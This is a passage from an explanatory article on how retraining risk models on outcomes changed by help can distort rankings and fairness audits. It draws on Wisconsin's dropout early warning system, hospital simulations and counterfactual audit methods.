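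Allocating help by the settled scores also wastes some of it. If the school distributed the same total amount in proportion to students' risk of failing without help, 33% of A and 46% of B would fail, or 79 of the 200 students, compared with 83 under the settled scores. Liley and colleagues prove that settled scores need not be the best use of limited help by giving an example in which another set of scores uses the same resources and slightly reduces the rate of bad outcomes, from 42.8% to 42.3%.

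*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors treat in proportion to the risk score, the score might settle at around 30% and lead to milder treatment than the patient needs. (The formula above, with r = 0.5 and k = 0.8, gives 36%.) The patient's actual risk then matches the score, so later data don't prompt a correction.

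### Example 3: failed delivery that looks like accuracy

If only 30% of the students in A take up the help in the first example, A's failure rate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 51%. This is still above B's 40%, so the refitted model ranks A first again and the school makes the same offers. Each year after that, the model correctly predicts that 51% of A will fail. The scores are steady because too few students take up the help to bring A's failure rate below B's.

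The school could not tell from comparing predictions with results that most of its places are unused. With full take-up, A's failure rate would be 30%, so 21 more students in A would pass each year. B also loses, because its failures would fall from 40 to 26 if the school gave the 70 unused places to students in B who took them up.

The table shows how well the original model would appear to perform if someone checked it after the first year of help. The AUC measures how well the scores rank students, with ties counted as half.

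| | No help | 30% take-up in A | Full take-up in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure in A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Actual failure in A | 60% | 51% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Total failures, A and B | 100 | 91 | 70 |

The model appears most accurate when the school does nothing and least accurate when the programme succeeds. With 30% take-up, its accuracy appears tolerable. In a group of 100 students, chance alone could produce a failure rate of 51% when the true rate is 60%, so staff might reasonably see no problem.

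van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a strong version of this for medicine. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They also show that when doctors who previously treated nobody begin to treat high-risk patients, a fall in the AUC means that the model has done good, and a rise means that it has done harm. Their setting is deliberately simple, with a single yes-or-no feature and an unchanging population. In a real school, a fall in AUC could also come from a new test or a different cohort, so it cannot prove that the help worked. But accuracy that never changes is a reason to check whether students are turning up.

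### When flags make failure more likely

The examples so far assume that help can only reduce failure. If flags lower teachers' expectations and little useful help follows, a higher score raises the failure rate, and h slopes upward. The formula from the second example still applies, with a negative k. Suppose the risk without a flag is 40% and k = −0.5. The scores climb from 40% to 48%, then to 49.6%, and settle at 50%.

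Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call this a self-fulfilling loop. Their example is a hospital model that predicts a patient's death and leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Such a loop produces the clearest kind of entrenchment, because the harm done by one model appears in the next model's training data as evidence that the group was at high risk all along. The trials discussed earlier make a large effect of this kind unlikely overall but do not rule it out for a single group.

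### When the loop corrects itself

Schools usually see what happens to students the model did not select, which gives them an advantage over banks and police forces. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies such cases, in which the decision determines whether the outcome becomes known, and shows that simple ways of handling the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness.

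In policing, the error can grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models a system that sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers record crimes where they patrol, so the system keeps sending them back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of their true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents to the data weakens this effect but does not remove it.

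Pagan and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. In an outcome feedback loop, the decision changes the student's result, as when a school assigns tutoring. In what they call an ML model feedback loop, the decision determines which results enter the training data. A school that records every student's results has the first loop but not the second.

Retraining can correct some mistakes without anyone noticing them. Suppose that half of group C would fail without help, but the first model scores them at 20% because the old data contained few struggling students from that group. The school flags students above 40%, so nobody in C gets help and half of them fail. If the school refits the model to that year's results, C's score rises to 50% and the school flags the group in year 2. By contrast, a bank that wrongly refused loans to a group would have no new repayment data from that group to learn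 from.

A longer training window delays help for C. With four years of data, C's score would rise to 27.5%, then 35%, then 42.5%, and the school would not flag the group until year 4. C would wait two more years for help, but the same long window keeps A from losing its places in the first example, so no single length is best for both groups.

Correction also requires the new records to be better than the old ones. If a district deletes incomplete records every year, and struggling students in C are the ones with gaps in their files, each new dataset will understate C's risk in the same way. The model also cannot correct a group's score if none of its features distinguish that group, because C's failures would then raise the scores of everyone with similar records, including students who do not need help. Finally, some school outcomes are recorded only for some students. A college that predicts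 second-year grades, for example, sees them only for students who return.

Scores that are too high are harder to detect. Suppose the model gives group D a score of 60% when its real risk is 20%. With help that halves the risk, 10% of D fail. Group A also scored 60%, but its score was correct, and the help lowered its failure rate to 30%. From these results alone, the school cannot tell how much of the gap between either group's score and its failure rate comes from an error in the score. It could find out by withdrawing the help, since D's failure rate would rise only to 20% while A's would return to 60%, but a year of students in A would have gone without help.

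### What decides the direction

In the first and third examples, A starts with the places, and what happens next depends on the share of its failures that the programme prevents. This share is the take-up multiplied by the reduction in risk among those who take part. A drops below B in the new ranking if

share prevented > 1 − (B's risk without help / A's risk without help).

If the risks are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, A loses its places when the programme prevents more than one-third of A's failures. In the first example the programme prevented 50% of them, so the places went to B. In the third it prevented 15%, so A kept its places. If a school improved its outreach and raised take-up from 30% to 70%, the programme would prevent 35% of A's failures, and A would lose its places the next year.

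Real programmes are often weaker than the one in the first example. The largest school trial described earlier found that early warning systems prevented about a fifth of course failures. With that effect, the ranking reverses only when the lower-risk group's failure rate is more than four-fifths of the other group's, as with rates of 50% and 60%. If the rates are further apart, naive retraining would make the difference in need look smaller but wouldn't reverse it. But students near the cutoff for a place have similar scores, so a modest effect could still change which of them get help.

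In the first example, the ranking switches back and forth only if the school has between 67 and 149 places. With 50 places, tutoring would reduce A's failures from 60 to 45, still more than B's 40, so A would keep the places. With 160, every student in A and 60 in B would get help, and A would again stay first because its failure rate would be 30% and B's 28%. A district that expands a small programme could therefore start to see unstable scores even if its model, its students and the quality of its tutoring stay the same.

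Recording past help as a feature can prevent the error, but only if the data include comparable students with and without help. Suppose the training data for the first example cover both year 1 and the year before the programme. The model can then learn that the failure rate in A is 30% with help and 60% without. If the school scores all new students as if they would get no help, A correctly ranks first.

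If the data cover only year 1, everyone in A had help and nobody in B did, so the help column is identical to the group column. Nobody can then determine from these records whether A's 30% is due to the help or to the students. The school could make that comparison by recording outcomes for a hold-out group that gets no model-triggered help. It must also set the help column to "none" when it scores new students. If it enters the help it expects to give, A's score drops to 30% again.

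Adding a fairness rule to each round of retraining does not reliably change the direction either. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studied a different loop, in which applicants adapt to a model that also labels some of its own training data. In that analysis, the group that started behind could end up no better off, even with standard fairness constraints in every round. In the school examples, a rule that equalizes scores or error rates would still rely on recorded outcomes that the help has changed.

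## Evidence that retraining absorbs the effects of help

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is the best-documented school example of a model retrained on students whom earlier versions had scored. The state piloted it in 2012 and withdrew its scores in October 2023. Most of the other evidence comes from hospitals, which learn patients' outcomes within days and can update a model many times before a school has its first graduation results.

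### One turn of the loop in ten years

Every year, the state fitted a new model for each grade, using the five latest cohorts with known graduation results. Statewide scores exist from 2013–14, which is consistent with a state analyst's slides in REL Midwest's *Making Connections* (2015). The slides describe DEWS as being in its second full year in March 2015, with predictions for about 225,000 students in grades 6 to 9.

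| Eighth-grade model for | Training data: eighth-graders of | Cohorts already scored in eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 2007–08 to 2011–12 | 0 of 5 |
| 2018–19 | 2009–10 to 2013–14 | 1 of 5 |
| 2020–21 | 2011–12 to 2015–16 | 3 of 5 |
| 2022–23 | 2013–14 to 2017–18 | 5 of 5 |

Perdomo and colleagues give the cohorts for the 2020–21 model, and the other rows follow the same rule. The state had already scored at least three of that model's five cohorts. It may have scored a fourth, because the eighth-graders of 2012–13 were in ninth grade when statewide scoring began.

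The delay comes from the label, which is on-time graduation. An eighth-grader whom the state flagged in 2013–14 could not graduate on time until 2018, so any help that followed first affected the model for 2018–19. The eighth-graders whom that model scored were due to graduate in 2023, a few months before the state withdrew the system, so one full cycle took almost ten years.

This timing limits what the Wisconsin study can show. Perdomo and colleagues, who published the final version in 2025, compared scores with graduation results for about 215,000 students who were in eighth grade from 2013–14 to 2016–17. On the schedule above, the models that scored those students were trained only on students who left eighth grade by 2012, before statewide scoring. The study therefore describes the accuracy and fairness of models that DEWS had hardly affected. Its data end in 2021, before any student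 scored by a later, more affected model had reached graduation.

### Equal risk, unequal rank

A DEWS score is a student's predicted chance of graduating on time. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. The model overestimated risk for both groups, but by more for the first, so a counsellor who worked down the list from the highest predicted risk would reach the White students first. Perdomo and colleagues found this pattern across the whole range of scores. They also found that students with disabilities and students from low-income families ranked behind other students at equal risk.

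The scores overstated risk for everyone, but most for the advantaged groups, so in one sense the model was more accurate for non-White students. That accuracy didn't help them get a place, because students got places by rank and the larger overstatement moved advantaged students up the ranking.

Retraining on the effects of help cannot have caused the disparity, because the models behind these scores were trained on students from the years before DEWS. Retraining could have changed the disparity later, in either direction. Suppose counsellors followed the ranking and their help prevented many failures. White students would then have received more help than others at the same risk, and their results would have improved more. The next models would have predicted lower risk for them, which would have reduced the disparity. If the help had little effect, the disparity would have remained.

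The pattern of use might have had the opposite effect. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged on to see the scores more often, and most of the state's Black and Hispanic students attend school in the larger urban districts. Effective help there would have lowered the predicted risk of non-White students in later models and moved them further down the list. But use was only weakly related to district characteristics, and the strongest correlation, with population, was 0.20. These data are not enough to tell which effect was stronger.

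### How much the high-risk label changed

Retraining can only absorb an effect that exists, so it matters how much DEWS changed graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues estimated this with a regression discontinuity design, using the cutoffs by which the state assigned its labels. A student was high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785, and low-risk if the score minus the margin was above 0.785. Everyone else was moderate-risk. Two students with almost the same record could therefore get different labels. If the high-risk label led to help that worked, students just inside the high-risk group should have graduated at a higher rate than students just outside it.

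The researchers fitted a line to the results on each side of the cutoff. They used 1,888 students whose adjusted scores were within 0.01 of it and whose districts logged on at least once a year. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate for moving from low to moderate risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, as the method requires. Halving the range of scores changed the estimate for the high-risk label to 5.7 points, and doubling it changed the estimate to 2.4. Both intervals included zero.

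An effect of 5 points is sizeable relative to the students' low risk. Moderate-risk students all had scores close to the cutoff, and 17% of them did not graduate on time. The table shows what a later model would learn about students who had barely qualified for the high-risk label, assuming a failure rate of 17% without it.

| Effect of the label on graduation | Failure rate with the label | Rate learned, 3 of 5 cohorts affected | Rate learned, all 5 affected |
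|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 19% | 18% | 19% |
| None | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| +4.8 points | 12% | 14% | 12% |
| +11.6 points | 5% | 10% | 5% |

At the central estimate, the label prevented about 28% of failures among these students, and a model trained entirely on affected cohorts would understate their risk by 5 points. Such an error could easily move a student across the cutoff. At the upper end of the interval, the model would understate their risk by two-thirds. If the label had no effect, it did not help the students, but their records are as good for training the next model as records from before DEWS. The study's results do not show which of these rows is closest to the truth.

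Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the predictions had affected graduation. They trained one model to predict graduation from the usual features and another that also had the earlier DEWS score and label. If staff had acted on the scores and changed outcomes, the second model should have been more accurate. The two were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.862 and 0.863. But the test works only if students with the same features received different predictions, and in Wisconsin that happened only because the model changed a little from year to year. The researchers warn that the test may have failed to detect an effect for that reason.

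The regression discontinuity is also limited because it measures only what changed at the state's cutoff of 0.785. Schools were free to choose their own cutoffs, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. If a school tutored every student with a score below 0.70, its graduation rate would not jump at 0.785, but the tutoring would still alter the training data. Contamination could therefore be larger than estimated, especially among the students at highest risk.

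For fairness, the effect in each group matters more than the average. The estimated gain from the high-risk label was 1.8 points for non-White students, 2.8 points for students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch and about zero for girls. All three are below the overall estimate of 4.8 points, so White students, richer students and boys may have gained more. However, the interval for non-White students runs from −7 to 10.7, and the other two intervals are about as wide, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

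### What reporters found, and the state's response

A 2023 investigation by The Markup found that when DEWS predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This roughly agrees with the academic study, in which just under 70% of high-risk students graduated. The Markup also reported that the model was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, and that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

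If the reporters compared false-flag rates, this is compatible with the finding that White students' risk was exaggerated more. False-flag rates tend to be higher in a group where more students don't graduate on time. In 2022, 94% of White students and 71% of Black students graduated on time.

The summary also overstates the evidence when it says that DEWS had no effect on graduation among students labelled high-risk. The study estimated a small positive effect but could not rule out zero.

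In an informal survey, 38% of the 80 districts that replied used the predictions, whereas about two-thirds of districts logged on each year between 2018 and 2021. The samples differ, but some districts may have looked at the scores without acting on them. One superintendent, Sara Croney, said of the state, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Districts that ignored the scores contributed training records that were unaffected by help the scores would have prompted.

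Schools did not always respond to a flag with help. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. If that made some of them less likely to graduate, the next model would have assigned even higher risk to students with similar records. Maurice Newton, a Black student at a high school near Milwaukee, argued in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that the words "high risk" do not motivate students to graduate. The study's interval is consistent with a small harm of this kind, but nobody has measured one.

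A spokesperson for the state education department defended DEWS as "math that reflects our systems". In a statement broadcast by PBS Wisconsin, the department said that DEWS predicts the future from the past "all in order to change course in the present". To the extent that DEWS did change what happened to students, it also changed the records that later models learned from.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused DEWS and a related system for college and career readiness on 12 October 2023. It told districts by letter that it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention race or retraining. In August 2026, its website still had a notice that it was evaluating the future of both systems. The pause could produce useful data, because students who entered eighth grade from autumn 2024 onwards have had no DEWS score in that grade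 or the one before. Their graduation results will start to arrive in 2029. DEWS will have had little influence on those results, although they will still reflect the help that districts give on the basis of local data.

### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the state's data about 160,000 students and their surroundings, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class size, spending and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students. DEWS labelled about 11% of students high-risk, so they compared the 11% whom each model ranked as most at risk. In the group chosen using all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen using only school and district data.

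The researchers argue that help would do as much good for either group. If it raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, the benefit is the same whether a student starts at 61% or 68%. Their conclusion depends on that assumption. If help instead prevents a fixed share of failures, say one in ten, it would prevent 3.9 failures per 100 students in the first group and 3.2 in the second, so individual scores would have some value in deciding whom to help. A school-level ranking would also overlook any struggling students in districts with good results. About 10% of the test students had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% but were not on the school-level list.

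Still, five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state has little need for a model to find them. Before it built DEWS, the education department asked for $20 million to send resources directly to struggling districts, but the governor cut the money from the budget. Civil rights lawyers have since also argued for this approach. In García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, recommends using aggregate data where it serves the purpose, partly because it protects students' privacy.

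Retraining could also distort a school-level ranking. A school that used extra money to raise its graduation rate from 70% to 80% might lose the money in the next round. But the state would know which schools it had funded and could take that into account, whereas individual records in DEWS did not show whether anyone had helped the student.

### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Wisconsin's students take years to graduate, so researchers who want to study several rounds of retraining have used simulations. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, started with real features and outcomes from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They then simulated doctors' responses to the predictions and changed the outcomes to match.

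In the 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, the researchers divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death and applied it to the next. They then changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a random share (between 5% and 75%) of the patients the model had correctly flagged, as if doctors had acted on the flag and saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. In every round, they set the threshold so that the model would flag 90% of the patients who would die.

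In the Boston data, when only 5% of correct flags prevented a death, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining and the false-flag rate rose from 56% to 73%. Performance got worse for one or two rounds and then roughly stabilised. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the theory of naive retraining predicts. According to the published paper, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, after one retraining.

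The size of the loss is harder to explain. Averaged over all rounds, the false-flag rate was 40% with no intervention, 52% when 5% of correct flags prevented a death, and 59% when 50% did. The first increase was larger than the second, even though saving 5% of flagged patients only lowers a 40% risk to 38%, which should barely change the ranking.

Another part of the simulation may account for this. The researchers assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model did not flag, so they also changed 1% of the unflagged survivors to deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and the model flags 90 of them along with 56% of the survivors. At the lowest rate of intervention, saving 5% of the 90 changes four or five records, and neglecting 1% of the 396 unflagged survivors changes about four more. The changes from neglect especially disrupt a model's training because those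 patients looked safe.

Altered outcomes also distort measured accuracy. In a separate simulation, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* changed the outcomes of patients whom a hospital model had flagged but did not change the model, and the model's measured AUC fell. Some of the loss in the intensive care study could also come from this distortion, if the test data included altered outcomes.

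The study also simulated two situations that have counterparts in schools. In the first, a hospital used a model to prevent kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. Kidney injury often precedes death, so preventing it had already changed some of the new model's labels, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A college that acts on attendance alerts and later builds a dropout model would have much the same problem. In the second situation, two models ran at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date, which reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

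Vaid says in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that the findings apply equally outside health care. That is reasonable for the mechanism, but schools could not use the simulation's numbers, because tutoring rarely turns a certain failure into a success quickly and its effects reach the data over years. More importantly for fairness, the researchers picked the saved patients at random from those correctly flagged and did not report results by demographic group. The simulation supports the claim that retraining absorbs the effects of help, but it does not show whether one group loses more than another.

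### Changes that have nothing to do with help

Other hospital studies found that retraining improved their models. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 had an average AUC of 0.875 on data from 2018 to 2023. Retraining it every six months raised the average to 0.893. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a larger benefit in a children's emergency department. The AUC dropped from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 without retraining, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining.

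In these two studies, researchers replayed past records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions. The researchers therefore measured the benefit of keeping up with changes in patients and care, but not the harm of absorbing the model's own effects. The intensive care simulation came closer to isolating that harm, because the model's own effects were large. A school will have both outside changes and effects from its own model. Never retraining avoids contamination from those effects, but it would have left the children's hospital with a much worse model after five years.

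Wisconsin's records show how changes in testing can affect which students are flagged. When the state brought in a new exam for 2016–17, the model had to combine results from three different tests. Its margins of error grew, and more students fell into the moderate-risk category and fewer into the high and low ones. Someone who saw only the drop in high-risk students might have credited the help. The data changed again in 2020, when the exam was cancelled because of the pandemic, so the state scored the next year's eighth-graders on their sixth-grade results.

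*Towards an Operational Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (2024) cites *When the Past != the Future*, a journal article from the same year on how drift in the data affects the fairness of predictive models in education. Comparing successive cohorts can reveal that a model has become less fair. But if the gap between two groups' error rates grows, the comparison alone cannot distinguish the effect of help from that of a change in the students, the tests or the grading.

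### New data that only some people have

Updating a model can push people down a ranked list even when nobody's outcome has changed. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied emergency departments, where doctors order laboratory tests for only some patients. The models predicted, three hours after arrival, which patients would need to be admitted. The researchers compared retraining an older model on the same kinds of data as before with updating it by adding laboratory results for patients who had them. The table shows the share of patients needing admission who were among the 20% at highest predicted risk.

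| | Retrained on the old kinds of data | Updated with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital: untested patients | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| First hospital: tested patients | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| First hospital: all patients | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Second hospital: untested patients | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| Second hospital: all patients | 37.8% | 40.6% |

The updated model found more patients overall, gaining about three for every untested patient it lost. It was also better calibrated for untested patients. At the first hospital, 22.7% of them needed admission, while the retrained model predicted 33.9% and the updated model predicted 26.7%. Yet untested patients nearly disappeared from the updated model's list, mostly because it had learned that patients without tests are usually less ill. That is true on average, but it means the model can miss seriously ill patients who have not been tested yet.

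The loss affected every racial group, but not equally. At the second hospital, among untested Black patients who needed admission, the share who made the list fell from 14.9% to 1.6%, the largest proportional loss of any group. Black patients there were also the least likely to have been tested, at 62% compared with 69% of White patients. At the first hospital, patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had the largest proportional loss, from 6.3% to 0.7%.

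The study tested hypotheses that the researchers wrote down in advance, using real patients from two hospitals, so the finding is solid. It does not show that retraining absorbs the effects of help, because the models never influenced the patients' care. It is relevant to schools because they also add data that exist only for some students, such as log-ins to a tutoring service or results from an optional diagnostic test. The direction of the effect could be different in schools, because doctors test people who seem ill, while students who never take an optional test may be the ones who have stopped turning up. A school's model might therefore raise the predicted risk of students without results.

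Even the plain retraining reversed the order of 4% of the pairs of untested patients that the old model had ranked correctly. Some reordering is therefore normal whenever developers refit a model on different records. If a few students move up or down a school's list after retraining, that does not by itself show that the model has absorbed the effects of tutoring. Siddappa and colleagues also cite work by Bilionis and others in which repeated retraining on the same features changed predictions more for some sociodemographic groups than for others, a difference that overall accuracy can hide.

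### No direct measurement in a school

None of these studies measured a gap between groups of students that widened because a school or college retrained its model. The Wisconsin study comes closest, but Perdomo and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether DEWS worsened existing inequalities in graduation. The risk is plausible, but nobody has yet observed the whole process in education. The case for it therefore rests on the theory, on evidence that help can work better for some groups, and on simulated patients' outcomes.

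Wisconsin may still have the records to test for this effect. Researchers could score the same eighth-graders with the 2016–17 model, trained only on cohorts from before statewide scoring, and the 2022–23 model, trained entirely on cohorts that the state had scored. If the later model ranked non-White students lower relative to White students, the cause might be retraining, the new exams, the pandemic or real changes in graduation. To separate these, researchers could train two more models, one on districts where staff used the scores and one on districts where they did not, and see whether the shift appeared only in the first. But the state's surviving log-in records begin in 2018, so they don't show whether anyone in the district looked at the scores of most students in the 2022–23 training data in the year those students were scored.

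## Why ordinary audits mislead once help has begun

An ordinary audit compares a model's flags with students' recorded results. Once a college starts tutoring flagged students, some of those results change. When a student who would have failed is flagged, accepts tutoring and passes, the audit counts the correct flag as a false positive.

The invented college from earlier, with 1,000 students and 200 places, is now a year into its tutoring programme. The model correctly flags half of the students in each group who would fail without help: 80 of 160 in group A and 60 of 120 in group B. Tutoring keeps 40 of the 80 flagged students in A from failing, but only 6 of the 60 in B, where fewer students attend and the sessions suit them less well.

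| | Without help (A / B) | As recorded (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, fail | 80 / 60 | 40 / 54 |
| Flagged, pass | 30 / 30 | 70 / 36 |
| Not flagged, fail | 80 / 60 | 80 / 60 |
| Not flagged, pass | 210 / 450 | 210 / 450 |
| Recall | 50% / 50% | 33% / 47% |
| False-flag rate | 12.5% / 6.25% | 25% / 7.4% |
| Precision | 73% / 67% | 36% / 60% |

The model and its list are the same in both columns, but the tutoring changes the recorded outcomes. As a result, an auditor who looked at recorded recall would conclude that the model overlooks struggling students in A and would ask for more flags there, while one who looked at false flags or precision would ask for fewer flags in A.

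A short formula gives the size of the error in recall. Let R be the true recall and s the share of failures that the help prevents among correctly flagged students. Of every 100 students who would fail, the model flags 100R, and the help turns 100Rs of those into passes. They drop out of both the flagged failures and the total failures, so

recorded recall = R(1 − s) / (1 − Rs).

If the help kept every student it was meant for from failing, s would be 1 and recorded recall would be zero. Two groups with the same true recall will have the same recorded recall only if the help prevents the same share of failures in both, unless the model finds all or none of the students who would otherwise fail.

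Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same bias in a hospital model that predicts readmission. When doctors tend to treat the patients with high scores, recorded precision is too low. The recorded share of unflagged patients who stay well can be too high, because some of them get treatment too. This second error would occur at the college if a lecturer privately tutored a student whom the model had missed and the student passed, because the decision not to flag the student would be recorded as correct.

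### Metrics that use the outcome without help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed replacing the recorded outcome Y with Y⁰, the outcome without help. For group g, the counterfactual versions of recall and the false-flag rate are

P(F = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, G = g) and P(F = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, G = g).

Precision and calibration change in the same way. These are the figures in the first column of the table, and help given after the flag does not affect them.

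In fairness research, "counterfactual" often refers instead to what a model would have predicted if the student had belonged to a different group. Coston and colleagues argue that using this kind of counterfactual in schools can do harm. A girl may be at high risk because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Treating her as if she had always been a boy could lower her risk score and keep her from getting the tutor she needs.

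The main illustration is a classroom where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes. If 8 of 20 boys and 8 of 20 girls would fail without a tutor, a perfect model flags those 16 students. All 8 flagged boys then pass, so an audit records a false-flag rate of 40% for boys and zero for girls. In a second classroom, boys and girls both attend, but the tutoring helps only boys. The audit again finds too many false flags for boys. Unequal access to help and unequal benefit from it can therefore produce the same misleading audit result.

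Coston and colleagues prove that equal recorded rates imply equal counterfactual rates only when a balance condition holds. It holds if, among other things, the groups have the same risk without help, the same risk with it and the same chance of getting it. It could also hold if the differences cancelled out exactly, but there is no reason to expect that.

### Correcting a gap that isn't there

A school that equalizes recorded recall between groups can create the inequality it meant to remove. For example, suppose a majority and a minority group each have 100 students who would fail without tutoring. The school's list has room for 100 of these 200 students, plus a fixed number of students flagged by mistake. Take-up is 80% in the majority and 20% in the minority, whose bus leaves before the sessions start. Every year the school moves places between the groups until their recorded recall is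 equal.

| Failures prevented among tutored students | Recorded recall, both groups | True recall (majority / minority) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Half | 42% | 55% / 45% |
| All | 29% | 67% / 33% |

When tutoring works, the students it helps are no longer counted in the recall calculation, and most of them belong to the majority. The majority then appears to be overlooked, so the school gives it more places. The minority loses more places as the tutoring becomes more effective. The list includes 50 minority students who need help when tutoring has no effect, but only 33 when it works perfectly. With 20% take-up, the number of these students who are tutored falls from 10 to about 7.

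The adjusted list reduces total failures from 150 to 140 because majority students are more likely to turn up. A school might defend the list on those grounds, but it could not claim that the list treats students in need equally, even though the audit appears to show that it does.

Coston and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of 100,000 people in two groups with identical risks. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, but it reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. They measured the true miss rate by averaging one minus the score among people who would have the bad outcome without treatment. This rate was 0.50 in both groups. They then applied a standard correction that adjusts finished scores until the recorded error rates match, which closed a recorded gap of 0.02. The true miss rate rose to 0.58 in the group treated more often and 0.64 in the group treated less often.

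### Estimating what would have happened

Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a helped student, so an auditor has to estimate it from similar students who went without help. Let m(x) be the failure rate among unhelped students with features x. A group's counterfactual recall is then

(sum of m(x) over flagged students) / (sum of m(x) over all students).

The estimate depends on several assumptions. The records must show who was helped, and one student's tutoring must not change another's result, as it would if tutored students shared their notes with friends. Students of every kind must have some chance of going without help, so that those who were helped can be compared with similar students who weren't. The features must include everything that influenced both the decision to help and the student's result.

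Suppose that the next year, 22 of the 110 flagged students in group A miss out on tutoring because of timetable clashes, and 16 of them fail. If these 22 are otherwise like the 88 who were tutored, then 80 of the 110 flagged students (16/22) would have failed without help. Adding the 80 failures among unflagged students gives a recall of 80/160, or 50%, which is correct. But suppose advisers had chosen those 22 to go without tutoring because they seemed likely to cope, and only 8 failed. The same calculation would then give 40 would-be failures among the flagged students and a recall of 40/120, or 33%.

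This last assumption is the hardest to defend in a school, and an auditor cannot test it with the data. Advisers may act on circumstances missing from the records, as they seemed to at Georgia State, and students who accept help may differ from those who decline it. If staff give help because of something they learned in conversation, the auditor needs a record of it.

Auditing only the unhelped students also misleads, because they are rarely typical. If the college tutors everyone it flags, none of the unhelped students were flagged, so the model's recall among them is zero.

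Coston and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which combines two models. One predicts failure without help, m(x), and the other predicts the chance of being helped, π(x). Each student contributes m(x) to the estimated number of failures, and an unhelped student also contributes a correction of

(Y − m(x)) / (1 − π(x)).

If a student with a predicted risk of 0.6 gets no help and fails, and 80% of similar students do get help, that student contributes 0.6 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.6 failures to the estimate. The correction is large because this student represents four similar students whose results without help nobody saw. With enough data, the estimate is reliable if either of the two models is right, but it still assumes that no hidden reasons influenced who was helped.

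They tested the approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The "help" was an investigation, and the bad outcome was another call about the family within six months. They fitted one model to all recorded outcomes and a second only to calls that staff had not investigated. The first model scored better in the ordinary audit, but the second scored better in the doubly robust audit. The second model also looked poorly calibrated by race in the ordinary audit, because staff investigated Black families' cases more often and investigation lowered the risk of another call. After the doubly robust correction, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families.

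The researchers could not tell from real data which audit was right, so they compared the models' predictions with later decisions by social workers. When each model selected half of all calls for investigation, the second model caught 73% of the cases in which a child was later removed from home, while the first caught only about half. This supports the corrected audit, provided that social workers judge risk well.

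### Why strict cut-offs defeat reweighting

Many schools help every student above a threshold and no one below it. For a student above the threshold, π(x) is then 1, and the correction requires dividing by zero. More data would not help, because the records contain no unhelped students above the threshold. A model fitted to students below the threshold will still produce predictions for those above it, but the auditor cannot check them. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases in which the decision was nearly certain, but at a school with a strict threshold, that would remove every student above it from the audit.

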